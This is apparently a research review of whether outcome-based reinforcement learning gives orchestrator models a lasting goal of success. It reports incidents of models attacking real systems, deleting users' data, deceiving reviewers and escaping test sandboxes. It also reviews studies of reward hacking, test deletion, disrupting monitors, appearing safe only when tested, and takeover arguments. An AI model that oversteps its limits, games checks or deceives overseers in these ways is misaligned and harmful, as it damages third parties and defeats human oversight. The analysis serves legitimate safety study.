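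In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then attacked an uninvolved real developer's software project and deceived the people reviewing its work. It continued after a reviewer objected, stopping only when it reached its limit on text. The developer never accepted its changes, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

Anthropic later replayed this run from points in the middle and late stages of the attack. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2 per cent of the replays, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). When the researchers added evidence that the people it was targeting were real, it stopped in 5 per cent.

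Anthropic also found four incidents in its own security tests, involving seven runs by four models. A configuration error had connected the test environment to the real internet, although the instructions said there was no access. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and they ended differently:

- Mythos 5 broke into a real company's database and stood down in replays only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.
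- Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the permitted target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with almost the same name, attacked it, and read and deleted users' data.
- An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that its target was real. In replays from that moment it stopped only about 5.5 per cent of the time.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible, recognised this, and tried to end the run. The command to do so did not work. The model tried to give up seven more times, and in between it broke into an outside party's system.

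The fourth case fits least well with the idea that models pursue success at any cost. The model chose to stop, but the test software kept prompting it for another action. An orchestrator that can report failure only by ending a job needs a working way to end it.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe. It also found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what the models had done. All this is evidence for claim (b), but it comes from single agents rather than orchestrators with subagents. It is weak evidence about claim (c), since a model with a longer-range goal could also spend a run looking for the flag.

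Less severe examples come from both ordinary use and testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories. Claude got around restrictions on data that required payment or a token, got around restrictions on its own tool for fetching web pages, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal.

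OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked other organisations, including the AI model repository Hugging Face, according to Rogero and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were apparently trying to cheat on their tests.

None of these incidents shows by itself that outcome reward caused the persistence. Anthropic searched its training records and found some tasks with flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. In a few, models invented data or guessed passwords and justified this by saying that the environment was simulated. In the family of computer-use tasks where this was most common, the rate for Mythos 5 fell from 0.65 per cent early in reinforcement learning to 0.14 per cent late. If outcome reward had been strengthening the behaviour, the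 rate should have risen.

However, the count includes only episodes in which the model wrote the justification down, so a fall could mean that the model cheated less or that it explained itself less. Anthropic found no single root cause. It suspects that most of the difference between models on the sandbox test comes from reward hacking, which can spread to other kinds of boundary-crossing after a model learns it in flawed training tasks.

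### Means-end reasoning, habit or misunderstanding

An orchestrator might cross a limit after repeated failure because it has worked out that crossing it will bring success. It might also be carrying on with a pattern that training or its own recent actions have made likely, or it might believe that the limit does not apply. These explanations predict different responses to a change in the job. Suppose the payments orchestrator has started having failing tests deleted:

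| Change to the job | Means-end reasoning | Habit | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions say that the final check will restore any deleted tests | Stops deleting | Goes on deleting | Probably goes on deleting |
| The engineer forbids deleting tests but has no way of checking | Goes on, if passing is all it aims for | Goes on, perhaps less often | Stops |
| A fresh orchestrator takes over at the same point with a short summary | Makes the same choice | Deletes less often | Makes the same choice, unless the summary clears up the mistake |

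Opus 4.7's behaviour fits the misunderstanding explanation best. When Anthropic replayed its run, the model acted against the real company about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference (67 per cent). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, nearly all of it read-only, and an explicit prohibition cut it to zero.

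The prohibition may also have signalled that the flag was somewhere else, which would give a model that chose its actions as means to a goal a reason to stop. The misunderstanding was also convenient. Opus 4.7 answered yes 75 per cent of the time when asked whether it had authorisation, but when asked who had granted it, the model answered every time that it had none. It raised the question unprompted in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

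Misunderstanding explains Mythos 5's behaviour less well. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers asked these questions separately from the task, so the model did not acknowledge the harm and attack in the same run. They found similar results in models from other companies. Repeatedly editing AISI's simulations to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the attack rate. In the incident that Anthropic found in its own tests, Mythos 5 sometimes noticed signs that it was on the real internet and remarked that its plan would succeed either way. A model that chose actions only for their effect on the task would reason this way.

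An older METR experiment, which Rogero reproduces, is also evidence against the explanation that models cheat simply because they misunderstand. A model cheated on one task 80 per cent of the time. Asking it not to cheat left the rate at 80 per cent, and asking it to use only the methods the task's designer likely intended raised the rate to 95 per cent. Asking it not to "reward hack", or explaining that medical researchers would rely on the result, lowered the rate to 70 per cent.

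Some of the Mythos 5 evidence fits habit just as well as planning. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but that the model almost never stopped an attack once it had begun. Fresh instances of Mythos 5 that saw single pieces of evidence from Anthropic's own incident, without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. When Anthropic replayed the incident with an automatic check that blocks risky actions, Mythos 5 often responded with a slightly altered version of the same action, which the check also blocked, whereas a good planner would have tried a different approach. The history of a long run seems to contribute to this behaviour, which matters for orchestrators because their histories fill up with failed attempts and new assignments.

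The models' written reasoning is limited evidence of why they acted. Thaman found an explicit written rationale in 72 per cent of reward hacking episodes, which looks like means-end reasoning. But according to Tech Times UK, AISI cautions that it cannot tell from its evidence whether Mythos 5's reasoning caused the attack or justified a course it was already on.

A developer would learn most about consequentialist goal pursuit from the change in the table's first row, because it affects only whether the shortcut works. The comparison needs two sets of runs from the same point in a stalled job, one with the notice about restored tests and one without. If the orchestrator keeps having tests deleted when deletion can no longer help, it isn't choosing that action for its result.

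## Whether being selected for success gives a model the goal of success

Suppose the payments orchestrator stops having tests deleted as soon as it learns that deletion cannot help. It is then choosing the action for its result, but we still don't know which result is its goal. The goal might be to carry out the engineer's instructions, to get a high score, or to reach some later end for which a high score is useful.

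The claim that outcome reward produces a model that wants success needs five premises:

1. Training on final success makes successful behaviour more common.
2. A model that succeeds on long and varied jobs does so by planning towards a result.
3. The result it plans towards is success, because training selected for success.
4. It wants the same thing in every job, after training as well as during it.
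5. It puts that result ahead of whatever else it cares about, including people's instructions.

Stories of AI takeover also need the goal to reach past the episode.

Premise 1 has the most support, although training can strengthen only what a model tries. The 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish reinforcement learning without some kinds of reward hacking because they never happened to try them. Early penalties can have the same effect. If the developer's checks catch a model deleting tests a few times, it may never try again, even where a subtler version would have scored well.

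### Planning towards a result

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* uses the example of a laboratory rat to explain when it makes sense to say that something has a goal. The rat has learned to take three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. An experimenter then moves the lever six steps away. If the rat still takes three steps and paws the air, it has learned a routine. If it takes six steps and presses the lever, we predict its behaviour better by treating the lever as its goal. An orchestrator that finds another way to finish after a subagent runs out of time has a goal in this sense.

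Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), doubt that powerful systems need to plan over very long periods. They separate short-term goals, such as designing a bridge that people can evaluate before anyone builds it, from long-term goals, such as a company's strategy for the next decade. They accept that AI systems with long-term goals may exist but not that these will dominate all others. They expect a firm run entirely by AI to have little or no advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

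Their main reason is that extra ability helps less the further ahead one looks. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones for forecasts a few days ahead, but far enough ahead no model does better than a rule of thumb. They also cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which future doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6.

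Barak and Edelman also doubt that short-term training will produce long-term schemes by accident. They imagine an AI software developer that writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accept a low reward now and score easily later. They expect that it wouldn't, because training maximises the reward on each task separately. Krueger and colleagues' cooperation game is a partial counterexample, since selection between agents led them to accept a lower reward now for a higher one later.

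Replies under the essay challenge both arguments. One commenter points out that chief executives also rely on experience, and that companies choose them imperfectly, so the test scores are weak evidence of how much more ability would help. The same commenter describes how short-term training could unintentionally lengthen a model's horizon.

Suppose a company scores code by what users report in the first hour after release, and the model learns to suppress error reports. Weeks later the company discovers this and trains against it. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer suppressing reports, or by suppressing them only in ways the company will never discover. If 95 per cent of the company's models optimize only for the first hour and 5 per cent optimize for a longer period, the company catches the 95 per cent and keeps the rest. The commenter put the chance of a significant tampering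 problem at 40 per cent, calling this a wild guess.

Another participant objected that the tampering would hurt the company itself, as fraudulent accounts would, so the company would deal with it. The reply was that training away each discovered case is easy and makes the problem look solved. This disagreement is about how companies would behave, and neither side offered experimental evidence.

Barak and Edelman wrote when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Models now plan well enough to finish jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, so premise 2 is stronger for work on that scale. This progress doesn't resolve Barak and Edelman's doubts about strategies that take decades.

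### Four motivations behind the same scores

Training scores cannot establish premise 3, because orchestrators with different goals can get the same scores. An orchestrator's goal may be to do what the engineer asked, to make the payments system work regardless of the engineer's instructions for repairing it, or to get the reward itself. It may also have some other goal, such as staying in the company's software for years, and succeed at its tasks in order to achieve that.

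These motivations lead to different actions when the instructions conflict with the score. Suppose the engineer forbids deleting tests and reading customers' records, but neither affects the score. In a separate experiment, the developer credibly offers full reward for a repair with an obvious security hole. Researchers call such an offer an honest test.

| What the model wants | Deleting tests would pass the final check | Customers' records would make a real repair possible | The developer offers full reward for a security hole |
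|---|---|---|---|
| To do what the engineer asked | Keeps the tests and reports failure | Leaves the records alone | Refuses |
| A working payments system | Keeps the tests and looks for a real repair | Reads the records | Refuses |
| The reward | Deletes the tests | Reads the records | Accepts |
| To stay in the company's software | Deletes the tests if it expects no one to mind | Reads the records on the same condition | Refuses, to avoid giving itself away |

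The middle columns describe two kinds of behaviour that people often call reward hacking. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) separates cheating on the task in the prompt from exploiting a badly designed reward, where training reinforces unwanted behaviour because it scores well. One can happen without the other. For example, if the grader favours long summaries, training will make the orchestrator's summaries longer even if it never cheats on a task.

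*The behavioral selection model* compares motivations by how strongly training reinforces them for the behaviour they produce. When the score has loopholes, training can reinforce wanting the reward, or wanting a later outcome that depends on being selected, more strongly than wanting to follow instructions. A mix of narrower aims, such as wanting tests to pass in coding jobs and wanting to please the judge in writing jobs, may be reinforced just as strongly.

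How much this matters depends on how often the instructions and the score conflict. Suppose honest attempts pass half the time, and 2 per cent of jobs have a forbidden shortcut that always passes. Attempts aimed at reward take the shortcut when there is one and are otherwise honest, so they pass 51 per cent of the time, while attempts that follow instructions pass 50 per cent. If the trainer repeatedly copies successful attempts, as in the receipts job, each round multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 0.51/0.50, or 1.02. Starting from 1 per cent of attempts, reward-seeking becomes as common as following instructions after about 232 rounds. With shortcuts in 20 per cent of jobs, it takes about 25 rounds. This calculation assumes that motivations are separate habits that compete, which may not be true of a real network.

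A model whose goal is the reward and a capable model with a long-term goal can both score well, so the score can't distinguish them, and other considerations have to settle which is more likely. A long-term goal requires extra reasoning, which favours the reward as the goal. A counting argument favours long-term goals, because a model could have any of a vast number of them and nearly all would give it a reason to score well.

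*Two Tales of AI Takeover* answers the counting argument with a parody by Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher. An image generator could draw a llama in its early layers, erase it, and then draw the picture the user requested. There are many possible llamas and only one way to draw no llama, but nobody expects image generators to do this. Likewise, the number of possible long-term goals matters only if we already have a reason to expect the model to have one.

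Developers can reduce the advantage of reward-seeking by permitting the shortcut in the training instructions, so that a model that takes it is still following instructions. Scoring each step on its merits, as MONA does, reduces the advantage of caring about the final result. It doesn't reduce the advantage of having a long-term goal, because a model with such a goal would also try to earn approval for each step.

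A low score might also change what the model believes instead of what it wants. Suppose an orchestrator that wants to please its developers loses reward because it refused to write expected answers directly into the code. Training could teach it that the developers wanted it to do so. It would then cheat to please them, and would stop if they convinced it that they didn't want this.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) explains why a model's motivation matters even when different motivations produce the same behaviour. A model that wants reward may find new and more harmful ways to get it as it becomes more capable, while a model with a patchwork of aims fitted to the training tasks is less likely to adopt strategies unlike anything in training.

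### From selection to wanting

Premise 3 moves from what training selects to what the model wants. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this step is invalid. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people do not generally aim to pass on as many genes as possible. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it in training. If the only rewarded object in a set of training environments is also the only red one, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching rewarded ones.

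Under Turner's strict definition, an agent optimises for reward only if it reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. The example of a cleaning robot shows why training might not produce such an agent. A person presses a button to reward the robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and the reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, which are mostly about rubbish. If the robot later discovers that it could press the button itself, nothing in its training has made it want to. If it wants things tidy, it also has a reason to avoid pressing the button, because it can predict that doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying up.

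Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the behaviour with the highest reward, but Turner points out that they assume an agent explores far more than any real agent could. For example, an agent that explored that much would travel across the world to try cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough.

The best reply is that language models, unlike the robot, are trained on text about reward, graders and training before reinforcement learning starts, so thoughts about the score can occur early and training can strengthen them. Turner wrote in 2022 that the essay had not analysed this case, and has since cited it as one reason to consider reward-seeking more likely. This difference also weakens the comparison with evolution, because our ancestors had no idea of genetic fitness and could not have aimed at it.

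The reply is stronger when the training tasks vary. Turner accepts that if a model trains on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task could strengthen its thoughts about reward, while each skill is strengthened only by its own task. *The behavioral selection model* compares this with the way language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorising each passage. When a model has no suitable habit for an unfamiliar task, a general wish to score well can still lead it to the right action, and training then strengthens that wish.

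In a review published with Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi agrees that reward does not become a model's goal by definition, but thinks various kinds of reward-seeking are very likely. This position is reasonable, since Turner's argument refutes the step in premise 3, but the conclusion may still be true for particular models.

### One goal, or a new one for every job

An orchestrator receives a different goal in almost every episode. On Monday it repairs a payments system, on Tuesday it cuts video clips and on Wednesday it compares scientific papers. Training on all of these may select a general ability to work out what the prompt asks for and pursue it. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes this as setting goals through the prompts instead of through the weights, and separates two claims:

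- For every episode e, there is some outcome O that the model pursues in e.
- There is some outcome O that the model pursues in every episode e.

A model may pursue a goal in every job without pursuing the same goal in all of them, just as every employee may have a manager without one person managing everyone. Evidence that a model plans competently in each job supports the claim that it has a goal in each, but premise 4 requires a single goal across all jobs.

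Goals that a model gets from prompts can still be long-range. In the essay's example, a model learns that a user has a meeting next Thursday and sets reminders for it, so its goal concerns something that will happen after the conversation. In its next episode, the model investigates a scientific question and no longer has a goal involving the meeting.

A varied set of jobs also discourages many fixed goals. If 40 of every 100 jobs involve repairing code and the rest involve reports or video, an orchestrator with the fixed goal of making tests pass benefits from that goal in at most 40 jobs. It may do badly when a report requires it to remove tests that no longer apply.

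Every successful episode does have one outcome in common, which is a high score from the grader. If following the prompt conflicts with scoring well in two of the 100 jobs, wanting to follow the prompt helps in 98 of them, while wanting a high score helps in all 100. More variety therefore removes narrow fixed goals but leaves these two general ones, which lead to different scores only in the jobs with conflicts. An orchestrator that always wants a high score could pursue a different outcome each day to get it.

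*Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that a model that wanted reward would probably not keep pursuing it after training. In ordinary use there may be no reward, so the model would have to invent a substitute to pursue, such as a number in a data centre. The essay predicts that the model would instead fall back on familiar behaviour, just as people who lose their religious faith do not usually devote themselves to what God would have wanted if he existed.

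Two possibilities weaken this objection. Developers may keep training models while customers use them, in which case reward continues to exist. A model that wants reward might also act as if it were in training whenever it was unsure, and so treat ordinary jobs much like training jobs. Both possibilities make it plausible that a wish for high scores would persist after training ends, but they don't show that the model would seek power over a long period.

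Wanting to follow the prompt might itself count as a fixed goal. A commenter on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argued similarly that a model that avoids causing harm in every context prefers the same outcome in every context. The author replied that harmlessness could filter the actions a model considers without the model representing a harmless world as something to bring about. The commenter saw little difference between ruling out harmful options and preferring harmless ones.

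Between jobs, an orchestrator that wants tasks to succeed has a reason to look for more tasks or prepare for the next one, while one that takes its goals only from prompts has nothing to pursue until an engineer gives it an instruction. Staying idle is therefore some evidence against a lasting goal of success, though an orchestrator that wanted to avoid suspicion would also stay idle.

### What a model would give up for success

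Premise 5 requires more than a goal. Thorstad distinguishes three claims about things that are useful for many goals, such as power or money:

- They would raise the chance of achieving many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Thorstad thinks arguments for catastrophe usually establish only the first claim but need the third. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about others and the law. The third claim would be true of an AI system only if its priorities were badly distorted. It would have to give far too little weight to people losing control, or value its own goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed that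 loss. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but not nearly enough to make the third claim true.

Thorstad also argues that modern models understand human values too well to follow an instruction to absurd lengths. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

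A model's answer to such a question is weak evidence about what it does during a job, as the separate questions to Mythos 5 showed.

The bank example also leaves out the effect of training on the model's other values. The reader has not spent years being rewarded for robbing banks, but outcome reward does reinforce an orchestrator for getting around an engineer's prohibition if the score ignores the violation. This can weaken whatever made the model respect prohibitions. This reply supports premise 5 for the ordinary conflicts that occur in training, such as whether to read forbidden records to finish a repair. It gives much less support to Thorstad's third claim, because nothing in training would reward a model for taking control from humanity.

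A more formal argument that agents tend to seek power comes from a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues. It considers many versions of an agent's values, made by swapping the rewards attached to different situations, and shows that at least as many versions favor keeping options open as favor shutting down. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on its actual values, not the reshuffled ones. He also imagines replacing the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents should then choose to count sheep. A defender could still use the theorem as a starting estimate for an agent whose values we do not know, but that estimate is little help with a particular orchestrator because outcome training does not assign values at random.

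### What delegation changes

Delegation strengthens premise 2, that success comes from planning towards a result. Much of a single agent's success at repairing code depends on small habits, such as reading the whole error message before editing a line. An orchestrator's frozen subagents supply those habits, so training the orchestrator mainly improves what it assigns, what it checks and how it responds to failure. Most of these decisions involve specifying a result and checking whether a subagent reached it. A fixed routine, such as assigning one subagent to each of 32 video files, may still be enough when the jobs are all alike.

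One participant in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay predicted that a car able to drive itself from New York to Los Angeles would break the journey into many short trips, and that nobody would train it by rewarding only its arrival. Orchestrators do break tasks into smaller ones, but Moonshot's training ends by rewarding success on the whole task. Turner has similarly come to expect the most important systems to be language models surrounded by tools and other software, with the model working as a tool. Training the orchestrator on outcomes moves some planning from that software into the model's weights.

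Premise 4, that the model wants the same thing in every job, becomes weaker. An orchestrator reads one goal and writes a dozen others, each for a different subagent. If the same model sometimes works as a subagent, it also has to adopt whatever goal another instance gives it. A strong fixed goal of its own would often interfere with this work.

But a goal can also last without any change to the weights, by passing from prompt to prompt. A commenter on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* imagines a model that reads a page with a typo and acquires a harmful goal from it. The model then starts copies of itself and gives each the same page, along with an update on what it has done so far. For most models that would be unusual, but orchestrators routinely write instructions for other instances. Notes that many instances can read and edit could preserve a goal in the same way.

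Delegation makes little difference to premise 3. All four kinds of orchestrator in the table could write the same fourteen calls for the payments repair, and an orchestrator that was hiding something would word its assignments to look innocent.

Premise 5 is also largely unchanged, because how an orchestrator weighs success against a prohibition depends on what earned reward when the two conflicted. But delegation can produce behaviour that looks like premise 5 without any model having such priorities, as when an assignment omits the engineer's ban on deleting tests.

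## What tests of outcome-trained models show

Orchestrators with different motives can write the same fourteen calls for the payments repair, so a model's ordinary work is not enough to show how outcome reward affects its goals. Some researchers compare models with different training histories. Others alter what a model believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour changes.

### Comparing finished models

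The 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* introduces a benchmark, *InstrumentalEval*, to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models trained on human feedback, where the reward estimates which answers people prefer. The benchmark has 76 prompts designed to draw out instrumental strategies, such as a model avoiding shutdown or copying itself. A second model grades each answer as instrumental or not.

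A difference between two such groups could have many causes. Finished models differ in size, pretraining data and amount of safety training. Models trained on checkable results also usually write out long reasoning before they answer, so a grader has more text in which to find a plan for avoiding shutdown. Training on human feedback is also reinforcement learning, usually with one score at the end of an answer, so the comparison is mainly between two sources of reward and provides little evidence about the effect of horizon length.

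The scores of a single model also depend on who runs the test. A version of the benchmark in the public collection Inspect Evals gives these results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that predates the company's outcome-trained reasoning models:

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Instrumental answers, Inspect Evals version | Instrumental answers, original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading shutdown | 20 | 95% | 100% |
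| Running multiple AI copies | 13 | 84.6% | 76.9% |
| Hiding unwanted behaviour | 11 | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Strategically appearing aligned | 11 | 36.4% | 63.6% |
| Hacking computer systems | 10 | 10% | 0% |
| Deceptive behaviour | 11 | 0% | 9.1% |

In the Inspect Evals version, GPT-4o gave an instrumental answer to 41 of the 76 prompts, or 53.9 per cent. A model can evidently score high without the kind of training the benchmark was meant to examine. The two versions' scores for strategically appearing aligned also differ by 27 points, which is large compared with the effects researchers hope to detect.

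### One model at sixteen points in its training

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, removed most of these confounds by following one model through its training. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers. The researchers ran the 76 prompts on sixteen checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developer publishes checkpoints from every stage of training, and used GPT-4o to grade the responses.

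| Point in training | Instrumental answers, of 76 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After copying example answers | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After training on ranked pairs of answers | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 22–43% |
| Step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9–25% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began, when the developer trained the model to prefer one answer over another. The further rise to the peak amounts to six prompts, and a second grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers at that point. The evidence for the later fall is stronger. Of the 19 prompts that drew an instrumental answer at the start, 13 no longer did at the end, and only three new ones had appeared. A split this uneven would occur by chance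 about 2 per cent of the time. The two graders agreed on 88 per cent of the final model's answers. In a larger model of the same family, the share of instrumental answers fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

Alparslan and colleagues cut every response off at 1,024 tokens, which could explain part of the fall. If the model learned to write longer reasoning during reinforcement learning, more of its responses would stop before reaching an answer, and a grader would probably find less to object to in them.

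If outcome reward steadily made models more inclined to use instrumental strategies, the share should have kept rising. Instead it fell, which is evidence against the general claim, at least for this kind of training. RLVR typically uses mathematics and programming problems, where staying in operation or gaining resources does not improve the score. The result therefore transfers poorly to an orchestrator whose jobs last for days and would often be easier with extra access.

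### Rewarding one behaviour and testing others

Other researchers choose the reward themselves and then test the trained model on something different. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and defecting gives a player a higher payoff in that round whatever the other does. The researchers rewarded the model for its own payoff against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect.

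They then gave it tasks outside the game, including dividing money with a partner who has no say and answering a narcissism questionnaire. It behaved more selfishly and individualistically than the same model before training. Narrow outcome training can therefore change how a model treats others in general. However, the reward was for exploiting someone, so the broader selfishness may come more from the behaviour rewarded than from the use of outcome rewards. Comparing it with a model rewarded for a cooperative result would separate these two explanations. The change is in whom the model favours, which is unrelated to how far ahead it looks.

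In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in environments where cheating worked. According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat drastically raised the model's rates of deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

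Anthropic's models and training environments are private, but Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models worked on hard programming-contest problems and earned reward when the tests passed. Three loopholes also made the tests pass: ending the program with a success signal before the tests ran, making every comparison return "equal", and rewriting the test report. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the instructions never mentioned the loopholes, but the researchers had first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing them.

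The design has a good control. Golechha and colleagues trained further copies in the same way with the loopholes closed, so any extra misbehaviour in the cheating models comes from the cheating and not from reinforcement learning as such. They then ran six tests of misbehaviour. The four runs that learned to cheat from the documents alone scored as follows:

| Model and run | Average misbehaviour over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
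|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The effect is narrower than the average suggests. In the worst run, the test of framing a colleague accounts for about 84 per cent of the total. That run is also weaker evidence because the 7B model drifted towards misbehaviour even in the control, where the loopholes were closed. Only the 32B model showed a clear increase over its control. OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, never learned to cheat from the documents alone. They did learn when they also had the hints, but the larger one then misbehaved less than its comparison models.

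Training on documents about cheating made two of the models behave worse before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not found this with its own models. Some of the spread may therefore come from ideas in the documents about what kind of model cheats.

When training penalised models for moving too far from the starting model, they still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. These models misbehaved less elsewhere than models whose reasoning mentioned the hack. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model which cheats without reasoning about it has mostly memorised a trick. If so, how far the misbehaviour spreads depends on whether the model associates its behaviour with cheating.

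*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* uses four artificial games to test how many kinds of loophole models find without a hint. Models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate the correctness of their answers, to copy text to score well on an automatic metric, and to alter an exposed score. Ordinary performance sometimes held steady or improved, and in those cases a developer tracking only that measure would not have noticed the problem.

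The tricks transferred to other tasks only to a limited extent. They also passed from a teacher model to students that imitated it, and in several cases a model that had learned a trick through reinforcement learning kept it longer than one that had learned it by imitation. An orchestrator that imitates an outcome-trained teacher could therefore inherit its shortcuts, though these might be easier to train away than the teacher's.

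All of these results support claim (b), that outcome reward teaches a model whatever raises the score within the episode. They also show that this training can affect unrelated behaviour. They offer little evidence for claim (c), which concerns goals that extend past the episode. Disrupting a monitor is an instrumental strategy, but a model can do it in a test lasting a few minutes without any aim beyond that test.

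### What later training leaves of earlier goals

Developers rarely start outcome training with an untrained model. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how goals from different training stages combine, using small networks that move through an 8-by-8 maze. An agent earned 1 point for reaching a target object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other move, with at most 200 moves per episode. Of the 108 agents, 12 had the same target throughout training and 96 switched to another halfway through.

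The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects it might never have seen together and recorded which one it reached first. With 24 objects there are 276 pairs. To test whether an agent's choices made sense as a whole, they gave each object a single score and predicted that

P(choose A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) that turns any number into a probability. They worked out the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores picked the preferred object 89.73 per cent of the time, where guessing would manage 50. Nothing in training had rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, yet the agents made them.

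The agents' preferences did not quite match what the researchers had rewarded, and tended to follow the shape of a target more than its colour. Agents also kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. When the two targets shared a feature, such as their shape, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second target, so reversing the order of training could change its final preferences considerably.

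This suggests that if an orchestrator learns a concern for working code from early imitation, later outcome reward might mostly reinforce that concern, as long as working code and a high score go together. This is an analogy from mazes, and the maze agents' goals were limited to the current episode, since nothing an agent did could affect the next one.

By contrast, new training can quickly undo learned behaviour when its reward directly opposes that behaviour. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small simulated networks first learned proper conduct from humans, then trained in an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. At the highest of four learning rates, 500 rounds of the new training raised the networks' probability of breaking the rules from below 0.007 to 0.999. At every learning rate, this probability passed 0.99 before the networks had encountered each situation five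 times.

Replay, in which a network keeps training on all its earlier examples alongside the new ones, prevented this and kept the probability of a violation at or below 0.0001. But replay also preserves bad habits. Learners that began with 2,000 rounds of task-only reward still broke the rules about 10 per cent of the time after 20,000 further rounds with humans.

Brown and Young's second stage never penalized agents for preferring the first target, because that target was absent. Here, the same situations came up again, but the opposite action was rewarded. A developer would expect outcome reward to erase a rule quickly where breaking it increases reward, and to leave it mostly intact elsewhere.

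### Character training against reward

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested that expectation on gpt-oss-20b. They gave the model a constitution, a written description of how it should behave, with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. They included the last two because those preferences are easy to measure and the model did not have them beforehand. They trained the model on documents about the constitution, then on example answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with a judge that checked each answer against the rules. The model adopted the preferences and became less willing to answer disguised harmful requests.

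The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rule against harm by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. In 60 steps, the share of these requests that the original gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully rose from 8 to 82 per cent. The character-trained models reached 60 per cent by step 60 and caught up by step 120. They still reached 65 per cent when the trainer continued to reward following the constitution on other prompts. Character training without the rule against harm slowed the change by about as much, so the rule itself did not cause the delay.

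The clearest difference was in the reasoning. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply. The original model did this before 34 per cent of its harmful answers, and often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. After character training taught the models that they needed a justification, training on the reward taught them to find one. Showing them the constitution again left refusals far below their earlier level.

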